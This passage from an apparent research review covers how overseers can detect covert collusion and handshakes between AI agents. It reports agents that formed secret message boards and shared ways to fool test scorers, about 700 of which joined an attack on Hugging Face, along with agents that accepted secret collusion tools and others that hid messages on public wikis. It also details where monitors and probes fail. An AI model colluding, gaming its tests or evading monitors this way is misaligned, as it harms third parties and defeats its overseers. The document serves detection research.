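The researchers then gave the public messages to monitors built on the same three models. Some monitors scored each message on its own, some kept notes while scoring, and others read the whole transcript afterwards. None saw the agents' private notes or internal activations. A handshake counted as caught if the monitor flagged at least one of the two partners. The researchers set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of ordinary agents.

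The next table covers the 45 handshakes that Gemini completed without guidance. The first figure in each cell is for a monitor with general instructions, and the second is for the same monitor after the researchers described to it the kinds of signal that agents used in other trials.

| What the monitor read | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages | 37.2%, then 42.2% | 35.7%, then 48.6% | 44.5%, then 41.5% |
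| Single messages, with notes | 30.5%, then 53.7% | 18.7%, then 46.1% | 28.0%, then 47.2% |
| Whole transcript | 21.8%, then 26.7% | 38.5%, then 52.1% | 17.1%, then 38.4% |

A monitor that flagged 5% of agents at random would catch at least one of the two partners 9.75% of the time, so the weakest results here are not far above chance. The AUROC for monitors with general instructions ranged from 0.52 to 0.70. Reading the whole transcript did not reliably help, although the signal lay in the exchange between two agents rather than in any one message. The descriptions helped most when the monitor kept notes, probably because it could follow a theme from one agent to another.

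If a monitor wrongly flags each ordinary agent 5% of the time, independently of the others, it will flag at least one agent in about 30% of channels made up of seven ordinary agents. Monitors could perform worse in a real workplace, because the researchers set each threshold using the same ordinary agents on which they tested the monitor.

Monitors caught guided handshakes more often than unguided ones. A Gemini monitor that read whole transcripts caught 82% of Gemini's guided handshakes but only 22% of its unguided ones, and a Claude monitor's rates were 78% and 38%. A developer who tests a monitor on agents with instructions to signal may therefore trust it too much.

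### When the monitor understands the hint

A monitor can also recognise a signal and let it pass. Kaushik and colleagues studied this in a second game, where the partners already knew each other. A schemer and an accomplice start with 40 points each and choose separately whether to take money from a passive victim. Each player who tries loses 10 points. If both try, each ends with 80, and if only one tries, that player ends with 30. Before they choose, the schemer sends the accomplice a message, which a "cop" also reads. The cop can deduct up to 35 points from the schemer without losing any itself. Even after the full deduction, a successful schemer would have 45 points, so when both take, both always end with more than they started with.

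In the simplest version, the schemer picked one of three messages: an open proposal to take the money, an open proposal to leave it, or a vague remark. After a vague remark, accomplices tried to take the money 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. With no message, they did so 40% to 56% of the time. An accomplice doesn't need much confidence that the schemer will take the money. If it thinks the probability is p, taking earns it an average of 80p + 30(1 − p), which is more than 40 whenever p is above 0.2.

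Across 21 vague wordings, the cops' written reasoning identified an attempt at collusion in 81% to 99% of cases. Every model gave the maximum deduction for every open proposal. For vague remarks, Claude gave it only 3% of the time, Gemini 46% and GPT-5.1 51%. When the Claude and GPT-5.1 cops deducted less than the maximum, they mostly explained that the schemer could deny having meant anything. Gemini's cop gave this less weight and deducted 29 points on average, compared with 16 for Claude's.

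The cop lost nothing by imposing deductions, so its leniency did not come from self-interest. Its instructions were to protect the victim and did not require proof, so an overseer could perhaps fix the problem by telling the cop to punish hints. That instruction would help less in the work channel, where the monitors could barely tell guilty agents from innocent ones and a stricter rule would mostly produce more false alarms.

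The models were better at using a vague message than at writing one. When schemers had to write their own message for a single game, Claude produced an indirect proposal in 9 of 50 attempts, GPT-5.1 in one and Gemini in none. In another version, the schemer played 50 rounds and saw how the accomplice and the cop reacted after each one. It was instructed to find wording that drew a small deduction but still persuaded the accomplice, with no mention of vagueness. Its messages still became less direct, and Claude and Gemini earned more as this happened. GPT-5.1 gained little, because its accomplices stopped cooperating as the hints became vaguer.

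### Accepting a ready-made channel

Kaushik and colleagues gave agents the goal of colluding and tested whether they could find a partner. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) instead tested whether agents given the means to collude would choose to use them.

An agent in a four-player game was offered either a private channel to one other player or secret strategic hints for the two of them. The offer stated that the tool was secret and unfair to the others, and there was no penalty for refusing. An agent that accepted chose a partner, and the tool became active only if the partner also agreed. Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused.

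Claude's refusals sometimes kept other agents from activating the tool too. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints, but it chose Claude as its partner 97% of the time and Claude turned down every invitation, so only 3% of the offers led to an active tool.

Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points to test whether agents accepted hints and a private channel only because they had been told to win. GPT-4.1's acceptance of hints dropped from 100% to 14%, but it still accepted the private channel every time. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rates fell to 24% for hints and 68% for the channel. None of the eight open-weight models changed its answers.

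Refusal also depended heavily on the wording. When a neutral description left out the unfairness, Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time, while Claude accepted the channel 100% of the time and the hints 49% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, followed the same pattern. An agent that accepts a neutral offer may not realise that it will harm anyone, so acceptance is weaker evidence of a willingness to collude. But chances to collude are seldom described as unfair, so a model that refuses only when the unfairness is stated offers little protection. Claude also refused tools that every player would have received on equal terms, so its refusals may have had little to do with fairness.

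Four small open-weight models went on to play using the tools. The partners coordinated against the other players and created lasting score gaps. When the partners had hints, some of this coordination was just following instructions, since the hints for the card game told them not to challenge each other's bluffs.

These agents didn't need a handshake, because the offer let them pick a partner by name. They also didn't have to come up with the idea of working together, whereas agents at OpenAI did that themselves in July 2026 and built their own channel.

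### The OpenAI message board

OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents at once on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Two staff members of METR, an AI evaluation group, and a researcher from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents did. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

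Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the internal model as a research prototype that was never meant for release, and says the tests lacked the safeguards in OpenAI's products. The incident therefore happened during testing rather than ordinary use, although it harmed a real company.

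Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. The first message on the main board was a request for help with one of these. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting, and the discussion turned to ways of fooling the program that would score them. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scoring program.

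The agents soon developed rules for working together. They began messages with a common prefix, gave themselves names and addressed replies to one another. One agent set up a personal mailbox, which the others did not use. Another set one up five hours later, apparently independently, and others copied it. To manage shared files, agents used HOLD to ask others to wait, VETO to block a plan and STOP to halt work, and they named an owner for each job.

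The rules worked unevenly. When a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond, a teammate announced a countdown to give the others time to veto, then restored the file. The owner later thanked it. Another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan and went ahead when nobody answered. In a third case, an agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset from an account it had no right to use. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed.

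Many agents helped the group to their own disadvantage. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task because the results might help others, and a few did so only after other agents pressed them. METR found very little explicit trading of favours and noticed no agents that took help without giving any. One OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why the agents accepted assignments from one another so readily.

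METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them alerted one. However, Kaushik and colleagues cite a 2026 case study by Paglieri and co-authors in which research agents both cheated and blew the whistle.

The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although other copies of that model had taken part. The investigators found that these assistants tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an assistant failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. The investigators did not catch an assistant lying but were not confident they would have noticed.

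### Messages on public wikis

In September 2026, the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, reported a second board in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. According to *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), the agents were working on some kind of web-research benchmark when they found that they could edit public wikis. They used the wikis to exchange thousands of messages about the tasks.

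Agents were active for roughly two months on DseWiki, a German-language programming wiki that had largely fallen out of use (Fortune, 2026). ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports about 18,000 posts on the site, which had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. About 98.5% of the agents' edits came from Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI often uses that service, but so do many other companies, so this alone would not identify OpenAI. Within days, independent researchers had found at least a dozen more sites with similar activity, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*.

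Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, expects more capable agents to create such channels more often, and worries that the channels will make it easier for agents to develop misaligned goals of their own. The Hugging Face attack partly supports this. The agents' basic goal, to pass their test, came from OpenAI, but contact with the group changed what they were willing to do to achieve it. One agent recognised that the attack went beyond its task but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined it.

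### Were these handshakes?

The cooperation in July was clearly collusion, because it harmed Hugging Face and undermined OpenAI's tests, and neither company had approved it. But for most of that time, the agents used no handshake in the strict sense.

The common prefix comes closest to an arbitrary signal, but METR believes the agents chose it because it moved their messages to the top of a long list. It also showed which entries were messages, but agents did not use it to decide whom to help. They generally helped any agent that turned up, and there were no outsiders on the board to exclude. On the German wiki, the place itself could have served as the signal. When a site has had 20 edits in ten years, an agent that finds thousands of new ones can be fairly sure that other agents wrote them.

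The conventions were also largely readable. HOLD and VETO kept roughly their English meanings, and METR could sort about 93% of the entries by type using simple text patterns, though most of these entries were fragments of files. But investigators needed a lot of context to interpret many of the messages, while agents often seemed to understand them at once. METR suggests this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. An overseer could therefore have seen that the agents were communicating long before working out what they were planning.

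The agents had no real identity check until July 13. One agent had mistakenly posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action. Another agent then announced that future orders to proceed would need its cryptographic signature. An agent signs a message with a secret key and publishes a matching key that anyone can use to check the signature. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages in total.

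This scheme has all three parts of a handshake. Unlike a code word, a signature identifies an individual rather than a member of a group, and an imitator cannot copy it onto a new message. The agents introduced the scheme where everyone on the board could see it, and they did so to guard against impostors, not to hide from OpenAI. At least one agent still acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

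### What training may have taught

OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved in the July board had tended to improvise unsanctioned message boards since at least May. Fortune (2026) reports that two OpenAI employees, speaking at the Black Hat security conference, traced the behaviour to May 7. As part of training, OpenAI had given agents tasks that should have been impossible under the restrictions of the test environment.

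OpenAI also tried to remove a board before the attack. It cleared the board by July 6, fixed the flaw it had found and resumed training, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Two days later, the agents had a new board that worked in a completely different way.

Training could have encouraged this, because reinforcement learning would make an agent that passed a task using a tip from a board more likely to look for a board next time, even if nobody intended to reward that. OODA Loop's *What Happened* asserts that OpenAI's models shared cheating methods on a board during training and "were trained on that basis". METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, so its investigation neither confirms nor refutes this claim.

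The agents may also have reinvented the board because they were capable and faced the same obstacle. The history of the main July board fits this explanation quite well. Its founder had known for seven hours that it could create entries visible to others before it thought of using them to ask for help. It may have taken the prefix from the name of an entry it happened to see. If training had taught it a complete routine for contacting other agents, it would probably have acted sooner and had a prefix ready. Training could still have taught it something more general, such as a habit of looking for other agents when a task seems impossible.

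OpenAI could test this by giving versions of the model saved before and after May the same impossible tasks, in sealed environments where the agents can leave messages. If the later versions look for one another more often, training probably taught them to. If they had learned a code, groups that had never seen one another's messages would choose the same prefix or names more often than groups of the earlier versions did.

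Conventions can also spread without further training. After July 13, a new group of agents found the old board and adopted the signature scheme from messages the first group had left there. Deleting those messages could have prevented this, but it would not have changed a habit already stored in the model's weights.

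## Can an overseer find a handshake from behaviour alone?

METR's investigators could read most of what the agents on the July message board wrote, but an overseer looking for a handshake may have only a record of which agents dealt with each other and how those dealings turned out. If the overseer can also run the agents, the most direct test is to change an agent's partner and see whether the agent behaves differently.

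### Swapping the partner

TF1, an evolved program that opens by cooperating twice and then defecting (CCD), is a good test case because researchers already know its handshake. Over 200 rounds, it scores 598 points with a copy of itself and 208 with tit-for-tat, but the scores alone don't explain the gap. Tit-for-tat differs from TF1 in many ways, and two agents can do badly together even when neither is trying to recognise the other, as when two cooks got in each other's way because they circled the kitchen in opposite directions.

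The overseer can narrow down the cause by pairing TF1 with a copy of itself and changing the copy's third move from defection to cooperation. TF1 is a finite-state machine, so its fourth move depends only on its partner's first three.

| TF1's partner | Partner's first three moves | TF1's fourth move |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | CCD | Cooperates |
| Tit-for-tat | CCC | Defects |
| Copy with its third move changed | CCC | Defects |
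| Scripted stranger that plays CCD, then always cooperates | CCD | Cooperates |

TF1 treated the altered copy worse than a normal one, even though the altered copy opened more generously. A player that simply rewards cooperation would not do this. The last row confirms the result with a scripted stranger, which shares none of TF1's design but makes the same moves as a copy would and also ends with 598 points.

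Replacing a defection with cooperation, as the overseer did here, is safer than the reverse. If the overseer had turned a cooperative move into a defection, an agent playing tit-for-tat would have retaliated too, and this ordinary retaliation would have looked like a failed handshake.

Changing one move may not be enough, however. Southampton's programs used a code that corrected any single mistake, so an overseer would have had to change at least two of the seven opening moves. An overseer who compared only the final scores could also underestimate how much the opening mattered. According to Knight and colleagues, TF2, the other evolved program with a handshake, can sometimes reach cooperation after a failed handshake through a complicated series of moves.

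The test also covers only the signals that the overseer thinks of changing. An overseer could try all 128 possible openings of seven moves, but nobody could try every possible sentence. Hartline, Long and Zhang raise the same objection to testing pricing algorithms on simulated data in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024). The algorithms respond to far more inputs than a regulator could simulate, and a developer could hide the ones that trigger collusion, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' real emissions from regulators' tests.

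### Mapping which agents work well together

An overseer with many agents can pair each one with every other and record the scores in a table called a cross-play matrix. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) define the entry in row i and column j as the expected total score when agents i and j play an episode together. They cluster agents with similar rows, meaning agents that do well and badly with the same partners, and treat each cluster as a convention. Their aim was to train agents that adapt to unfamiliar partners, but an overseer could use the same clustering step to look for groups.

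In their tasks, both players always receive the same score. In the prisoner's dilemma the scores can differ, so the next table gives the row player's points over 200 rounds. Grudger is the strategy that cooperates until its opponent defects, then defects in every later round.

| | TF1 | Second copy of TF1 | Tit-for-tat | Grudger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF1 | 598 | 598 | 208 | 208 |
| Second copy of TF1 | 598 | 598 | 208 | 208 |
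| Tit-for-tat | 203 | 203 | 600 | 600 |
| Grudger | 203 | 203 | 600 | 600 |

The matrix splits neatly into two groups, but only one of them has a handshake. Tit-for-tat and Grudger do well together because neither defects first. The scores alone don't reveal this difference, so a group in the matrix is only a reason to run the partner-swap test on its members. (Knight and colleagues do say that Grudger effectively has a handshake of constant cooperation. But that signal is not arbitrary, since it consists of the very behaviour that Grudger rewards.)

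The overseer also has to decide how many groups to look for. Sriraman and colleagues set this number in advance, but statistical checks or knowledge of the task can guide the choice. They also tried a method that estimates how strongly each agent belongs to each convention. This method assumes that any two followers of a convention work well together. That assumption fails when members have different roles, as with Southampton's leader and its supporters.

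Some agents may know several conventions, so their rows would match more than one group. An agent that treated strangers normally and gave its partners only slightly better terms would be even harder to spot. The work also grows quickly with the number of agents, since 100 agents make 5,050 pairings, including each agent paired with a copy of itself.

### Finding a signal in the logs

If the overseer can't rerun the agents, it can still check whether a suspected signal predicts cooperation in past matches. Suppose it has logs of 200 matches played by one agent. In 50 of them, the partner opened with CCD, and the agent then cooperated in 48. It cooperated in 12 of the other 150.

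Mutual information measures how much knowing the opening reduces uncertainty about what follows. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. For an event with probability p, the uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The agent cooperated in 60 of the 200 matches, or 30%, so the uncertainty before seeing the opening is H(0.30) = 0.88 bits. After CCD, the agent cooperates 96% of the time, which leaves H(0.96) = 0.24 bits. After any other opening, it cooperates 8% of the time, which leaves H(0.08) = 0.40 bits. A quarter of the matches had the CCD opening, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.24 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.36 bits. The mutual information is the difference between 0.88 and 0.36, about 0.52 bits.

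A permutation test shows whether chance could explain the 0.52 bits of mutual information. The overseer shuffles the labels "CCD" and "other" among the 200 matches, recalculates the mutual information, and repeats this thousands of times. Each shuffle keeps the 50 CCD labels and the 60 cooperative matches but breaks any link between them. On average, 15 of the 50 matches labelled CCD will then be cooperative, and the mutual information will be about 0.004 bits. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that reach 0.52 bits, and here practically none would.

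The result rules out chance but not ordinary reciprocity. Suppose the agent plays tit-for-tat, most partners that open with CCD come from one developer whose programs cooperate from the fourth round on, and the other partners mostly defect. By copying each partner's last move, the agent could easily produce the same counts, 48 of 50 and 12 of 150, without recognising anyone. The mutual information would again be 0.52 bits, and the permutation test would give the same result.

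To separate the two explanations, the overseer has to change the opening and keep the later moves the same. It could use a scripted partner that plays either CCD or CCC and then always cooperates. Tit-for-tat would cooperate with both, except for one defection in reply to the D in CCD. An agent with TF1's handshake would cooperate only with the partner that played CCD.

An early detector looked for links between agents' actions instead of between an opening and its result. In *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022) used mutual information to detect varying levels of collusion in repeated Rock Paper Scissors, then extended the method to poker. Rock Paper Scissors suits this method because honest players have little reason to make related choices, whereas honest agents in a market often do. Hartline and colleagues give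 the example of hotels in a business district, which all charge more on weekdays because they all know that demand is higher. An overseer would have to compare prices under similar demand to avoid mistaking this pattern for collusion.

### A false alarm in the wiki logs

The way the overseer selects the data can also make a permutation test go wrong. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) analysed the logs of the German wiki that agents had used as a message board. The analysis paired edits to the same page within 24 hours and tested whether the two edits came from different agents more often than chance would predict.

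An error in the first attempt produced a p-value of about 0.0005, which looked like strong evidence of coordination. Murtuza's program had already discarded every pair in which one agent made both edits, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs involved different agents and no shuffle could produce a higher count. The p-value was the lowest that 2,000 shuffles can give. Murtuza noticed the mistake because the number of cross-agent pairs equalled the total number of pairs.

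After the correction, different agents made the two edits in 88.55% of 27,162 pairs. This was significantly less than in the shuffled data, because agents often made several edits in a row to the same page. The test was poorly suited to finding coordination in any case, because with 606 equally active agents, about 99.8% of random pairs would involve two different agents.

Yet the agents were plainly communicating. Murtuza found signs of messages in 4,320 of 13,692 edits, or 31.6%. An earlier search for words such as "message" and "reply" had found only 33, because the agents used terms such as "relay", "cohort" and "timer". An overseer relying on either the corrected test or the earlier word search would have missed most of the communication, even though the agents had made no effort to hide it.

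Busy pages distorted the results too. When Murtuza included eight heavily edited pages, such as the wiki's front page, the number of pairs rose from 27,162 to 556,513. Many agents had edited those pages simply because every visitor does.

### Measuring who gains

Another approach is to ignore the signal and look for its effect on results. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured regret, which is how much more an agent could have earned by changing only its own choice. Suppose two of six agents divide the best tasks between them and have a regret of 1 point each, while the other four have a regret of 4 points each. The pair's "coalition advantage" is the difference between the two averages, 3 points.

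Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models on teamwork tasks, such as dividing up software jobs. They gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel but did not tell them to collude, and compared the results with those of a team that had only a public channel. A separate model, GPT-5.4, read the conversations and rated the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5.

The private channel raised the average rating by 0.51, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.71. Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but its interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the rise could easily be chance. The advantage went up in 11 of the 19 models, which is also close to what chance would produce, and in 15 when the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward. In a longer test of GPT-4.1 mini, with 50 paired runs, it rose by a significant 2.18 even without that instruction. But the researchers had picked this model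 because it stood out in the first round, and they treat the result as exploratory.

The higher ratings are also weak evidence of collusion. In one message that Nakamura and colleagues present as an example of unprompted collusion, an agent claims a task that suits its skills and suggests that the pair avoid duplicating work, which a manager might welcome. They acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra channel.

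Results from a simulated hospital show why an overseer should compare groups of agents instead of looking only at the team's total. Some coalitions were told to benefit themselves without lowering the team's results. When they included the agent that controlled shared supplies, they usually gained an advantage over the other agents. The team still did about as well as an honest one, so an overseer who checked only the total would have found nothing wrong.

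To calculate coalition advantage, however, the overseer must already know which agents might be working together. If it tested all 4,950 possible pairs among 100 agents with a false-positive rate of 5%, it would flag nearly 250 innocent pairs. The overseer also needs a clear objective and a way to credit each agent with its share of the reward.

Hartline and colleagues designed an audit that avoids the first problem by examining one seller at a time. It measures calibrated regret, which is how much more the seller would have earned, for each price it charged, by charging some other price on those same occasions. A seller that keeps adjusting to the market should have little regret, whatever its rivals do.

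In one of their examples, two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and buyers value each product at random between 0 and 1. Competition leads to prices of about 0.50 and 0.55, but the sellers could earn more in total by colluding at 0.60 and 0.66. When the rival charges 0.66, the first seller makes an average profit of 0.171 per buyer at a price of 0.60, but would make 0.177 at 0.52. The difference of 0.006 is its regret, and with enough data the audit would detect it.

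But the auditor doesn't know the seller's true cost. If the cost were about 0.26 instead of 0.1, 0.60 would be the seller's best price and its regret would be zero. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) shows that an algorithm can pass the audit by setting prices as if its costs were higher. Hartline and colleagues accept this gap in their original audit because a regulator cannot see a seller's private information. The original audit also required the algorithm to give every possible price some chance of being chosen, so that the auditor could estimate what other prices would have earned. The 2025 version drops this requirement and instead assumes the highest regret that fits the data.

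Neither version tests whether a seller recognises its rival. An overseer looking for a handshake could calculate regret separately for deals that contain the suspected signal, because averaging over all deals would dilute the effect. If only 5% of deals involve a partner, a regret of 0.006 on those deals would add only 0.0003 to the overall average.

### Agents from several organisations

The purchasing agent and the sales agent in the earlier example belong to different companies, and neither company can inspect the other's model. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a detector for this situation. It would use only the agents' observable behaviour, such as their messages, timing and use of software tools, and might have access to only some of that.

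Ghanem builds on *Audit the Whisper* (2025), a detector that also works from agents' visible behaviour and measures mutual information across repeated runs. According to Ghanem, its tests covered only one family of hidden codes, with agents that had no tools. The new proposal combines mutual information with four other measures:

- whether results change when the analyst shuffles the agents' identities
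- unusual patterns in wording
- the timing of messages and actions
- the order and content of tool calls

A classifier would turn these measures into one score. To set the threshold, the overseer would run the detector on episodes without collusion and choose a score that only 1% or 0.1% of them exceed. The planned tests include a simulated procurement auction in which the colluders rewrite their code up to eight times to avoid detection. That would be a much harder test than one with a fixed code.

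Nobody has yet shown that the detector works. Ghanem states that all the numbers in the results tables are placeholders, including an AUROC of 0.99 against known codes.

The design also depends heavily on its baseline. Shuffling identities works only if honest agents are interchangeable, but a supplier with lower costs will win more auctions without colluding. Mutual information between a bid and the winner is also above zero in an honest auction, because bids decide who wins. The collusion-free episodes can correct for this only if they resemble the real market. For a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the overseer would need roughly a thousand such episodes, and it may be unable to certify that many real auctions as honest.

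### What each method needs

The methods differ in how much access they require and in what the overseer has to know beforehand.

| Method | Access | Repeated runs | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner swap | Run the agent and control its partner's moves | A few, if the effect is large | The same partner with the original opening |
| Cross-play matrix | Run every agent with every other | At least one per pair | None, but the overseer chooses the number of groups |
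| Mutual information | Logs of signals and results | Many similar matches | Shuffled logs |
| Nakamura and colleagues' audit | All choices and rewards, and the names of the suspects | The same tasks with and without a private channel | A team with only a public channel |
| Hartline and colleagues' audit | One seller's prices and sales | Many rounds | The seller's best alternative prices at a plausible cost |
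| Ghanem's proposal | Some messages, tool calls and timings | Many episodes | Episodes without collusion |

Kaushik and colleagues tested language-model monitors that needed only a single conversation, less than any of these methods, but the monitors missed many handshakes.

A company can run a version of the partner-swap test without access to anyone else's model. If the purchasing company suspects that its agent accepts higher prices in response to a certain phrase, it can test for positive listening by replaying each saved conversation to the agent, once with the phrase and once with a rewording.

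The phrase might simply be persuasive, so the company should also reword other parts of the messages and see whether that has a similar effect. It could then insert the phrase into another supplier's messages. If the agent starts accepting higher prices from that supplier too, an imitator could exploit the same weakness.

The number of replays needed depends on how strong the effect is. If the phrase raises acceptance of a high price from 8% to 96%, ten replays of each version will usually be enough. If it raises acceptance only from 50% to 55%, the company would need about 1,600 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a false-positive rate of 5%.

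Without a particular phrase in mind, the company could use mutual information to search its logs for candidates. If it screened 1,000 harmless phrases at a 5% false-positive rate, about 50 would look suspicious by chance. Replays could eliminate most of those, but they would not help the company find a signal it had not thought to search for.

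## Do the agents' internal states reveal more?

The purchasing company in that example could only test phrases it had thought of. A white-box monitor may not need a list of phrases, because it also reads the agents' activations, which are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. If colluding agents compute something that honest agents don't, the difference may be visible in the activations even when the agents' words look ordinary.

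### How a probe works

The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple formula that turns a model's activations into one score. In Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, each layer represents a word or word fragment as 5,120 numbers. To train a probe, researchers record these numbers at the end of messages from agents they have labelled as colluding or honest, and rescale each number to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, then finds the weights that best separate the two groups. The score of a new agent is

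s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …,

where each z is an activation and each w is its weight. With only two activations and weights of 0.6 and 0.8, an agent with activations 2 and 1 would score 2.0, and one with −0.5 and 0.25 would score −0.1. The first looks more like the colluders in the training data.

Collusion takes at least two agents, and the overseer doesn't know which ones. A set of n agents can form 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible groups, which is every subset except the empty one and the n single agents. Four agents can form 11 groups and ten can form 1,013, so testing each group separately would produce many false alarms.

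Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, propose HELIOS, a framework that treats this as one test. A likelihood ratio compares how probable the agents' scores are if a given group is colluding with how probable they are if nobody is. The test uses the group with the highest ratio. If scores follow bell curves and collusion raises every colluder's average by the same amount, the best group of a given size is always the one with the highest scores, so the monitor doesn't have to check every group. For two colluders among four agents, the test becomes what Rose and colleagues call Deception Split, the average of the top two scores minus the average of the bottom two. If only one agent stands out, it becomes Peak Suspicion, the highest score.

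Deception Split and Peak Suspicion can rank teams differently. Suppose the agents in one team score 2.0, 1.6, 0.2 and −0.2, and those in another score 2.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. Deception Split gives the teams 1.8 and 1.2, so the first looks more suspicious. Peak Suspicion gives them 2.0 and 2.4, so the second looks more suspicious. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best for every group size and signal strength, so they also tried three methods without this kind of derivation. Activation Alignment measures how similar the agents' activations are, Sorted Concatenation trains a classifier on all the agents' activations together, and the Asymmetry Probe trains a classifier on four summaries of the agents' scores.

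### Committees and card counters

Rose and colleagues tested these methods on NARCBench, a benchmark with three environments. In Core, four agents sit on a committee that must choose between two options, such as which patient receives a liver. Two of them have secret instructions to push the worse option and can plan in a private channel. In Transfer, the agents collude in six other kinds of work, including code review, stock recommendations and news writing.

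The third environment, Stego, is a blackjack table. One player counts cards and uses small talk to tell a partner whether the remaining cards favour the players. The partner then bets more or sits out. Each pair invents its own code beforehand. In one code, a complaint about the weather meant the count was low, and enthusiasm about the table's luck meant it was high.

For each of four open-weight models, the researchers trained separate probes only on committees, then applied them to the other environments. The table shows the best method's AUROC and the average across all five methods.

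| | Transfer, best | Transfer, average | Stego, best | Stego, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.93 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.86 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

An overseer would have to choose a method before seeing these results, and the choice can matter a lot. On the card game with GPT-OSS-20B, Activation Alignment scored 0.99, while Deception Split scored 0.40, worse than guessing.

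Monitors that read only the table talk had more trouble. Claude Sonnet 5 caught 11 of the 20 colluding runs, with no false alarms, when its prompt included examples from the committee task, the same environment the probes had trained on. With examples of card counting it caught all 20, again without a false alarm. The probes' advantage is therefore that they worked without examples of this kind of collusion. (Behaviour gave something away too. The partner's bets had an average correlation of 0.42 with the count, compared with about zero for honest players.)

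Transfer is harder, and a high AUROC can hide how many cases a monitor misses at a tolerable false-positive rate. With Llama, the best method caught only 38% of colluding runs at a 1% false-positive rate. Even that rate is nominal. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) point out in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* that each environment had at most 36 honest runs, so 1% meant no false alarms. Detection on Transfer was harder still in larger teams. With two colluders among eight Qwen agents instead of four, the best AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.64, although it stayed close to 1 in the card game.

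### An instruction or a decision?

Every colluder in NARCBench had been told to collude, and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent acted on it. Rose and colleagues tried to prevent this by varying the wording and giving all agents the same final prompt, but the colluders' instructions were still in their context.

Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction as the colluders but refused it. A probe trained with the NARCBench method could not tell the two groups apart, with an AUROC of 0.46. Including refusers in the training data raised the AUROC to 1.00. It fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages from the context and scored the same public messages again. The unfamiliar input may partly explain the drop, but the probe also flagged 59% of the episodes in which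 agents received the instruction and did nothing in response.

The researchers then gave agents a free choice and trained a probe to separate those that joined from those that refused. Both groups had the same prompt, so the probe could not rely on the instruction. It still had an AUROC of 0.73 after they removed the instruction, so the activations contain some information about the decision. The probe was a weak monitor, catching 45% of attempts at a false-positive rate of 1%, and more training examples didn't help.

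Another of their experiments is closer to a handshake learned in training, which would not depend on an instruction. They fine-tuned a model on colluders' replies with the instructions removed, which put the goal into its weights. Their earlier probe separated these agents from agents fine-tuned on honest replies with an AUROC of 0.995, even though no prompt mentioned collusion. But at its original threshold, the probe flagged 21% of the runs with honest fine-tuned agents, and it may have detected traces of the colluders' style instead of a goal.

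Mohsin and Rahman interpret the probes as mostly detecting an active collusive goal that the agent has not refused. If they are right, the probes might miss some handshakes. TF1 cooperates after CCD because a table specifies that move, and a language model might acquire a similar habit without representing it as a plan against anyone.

### Collusion without instructions

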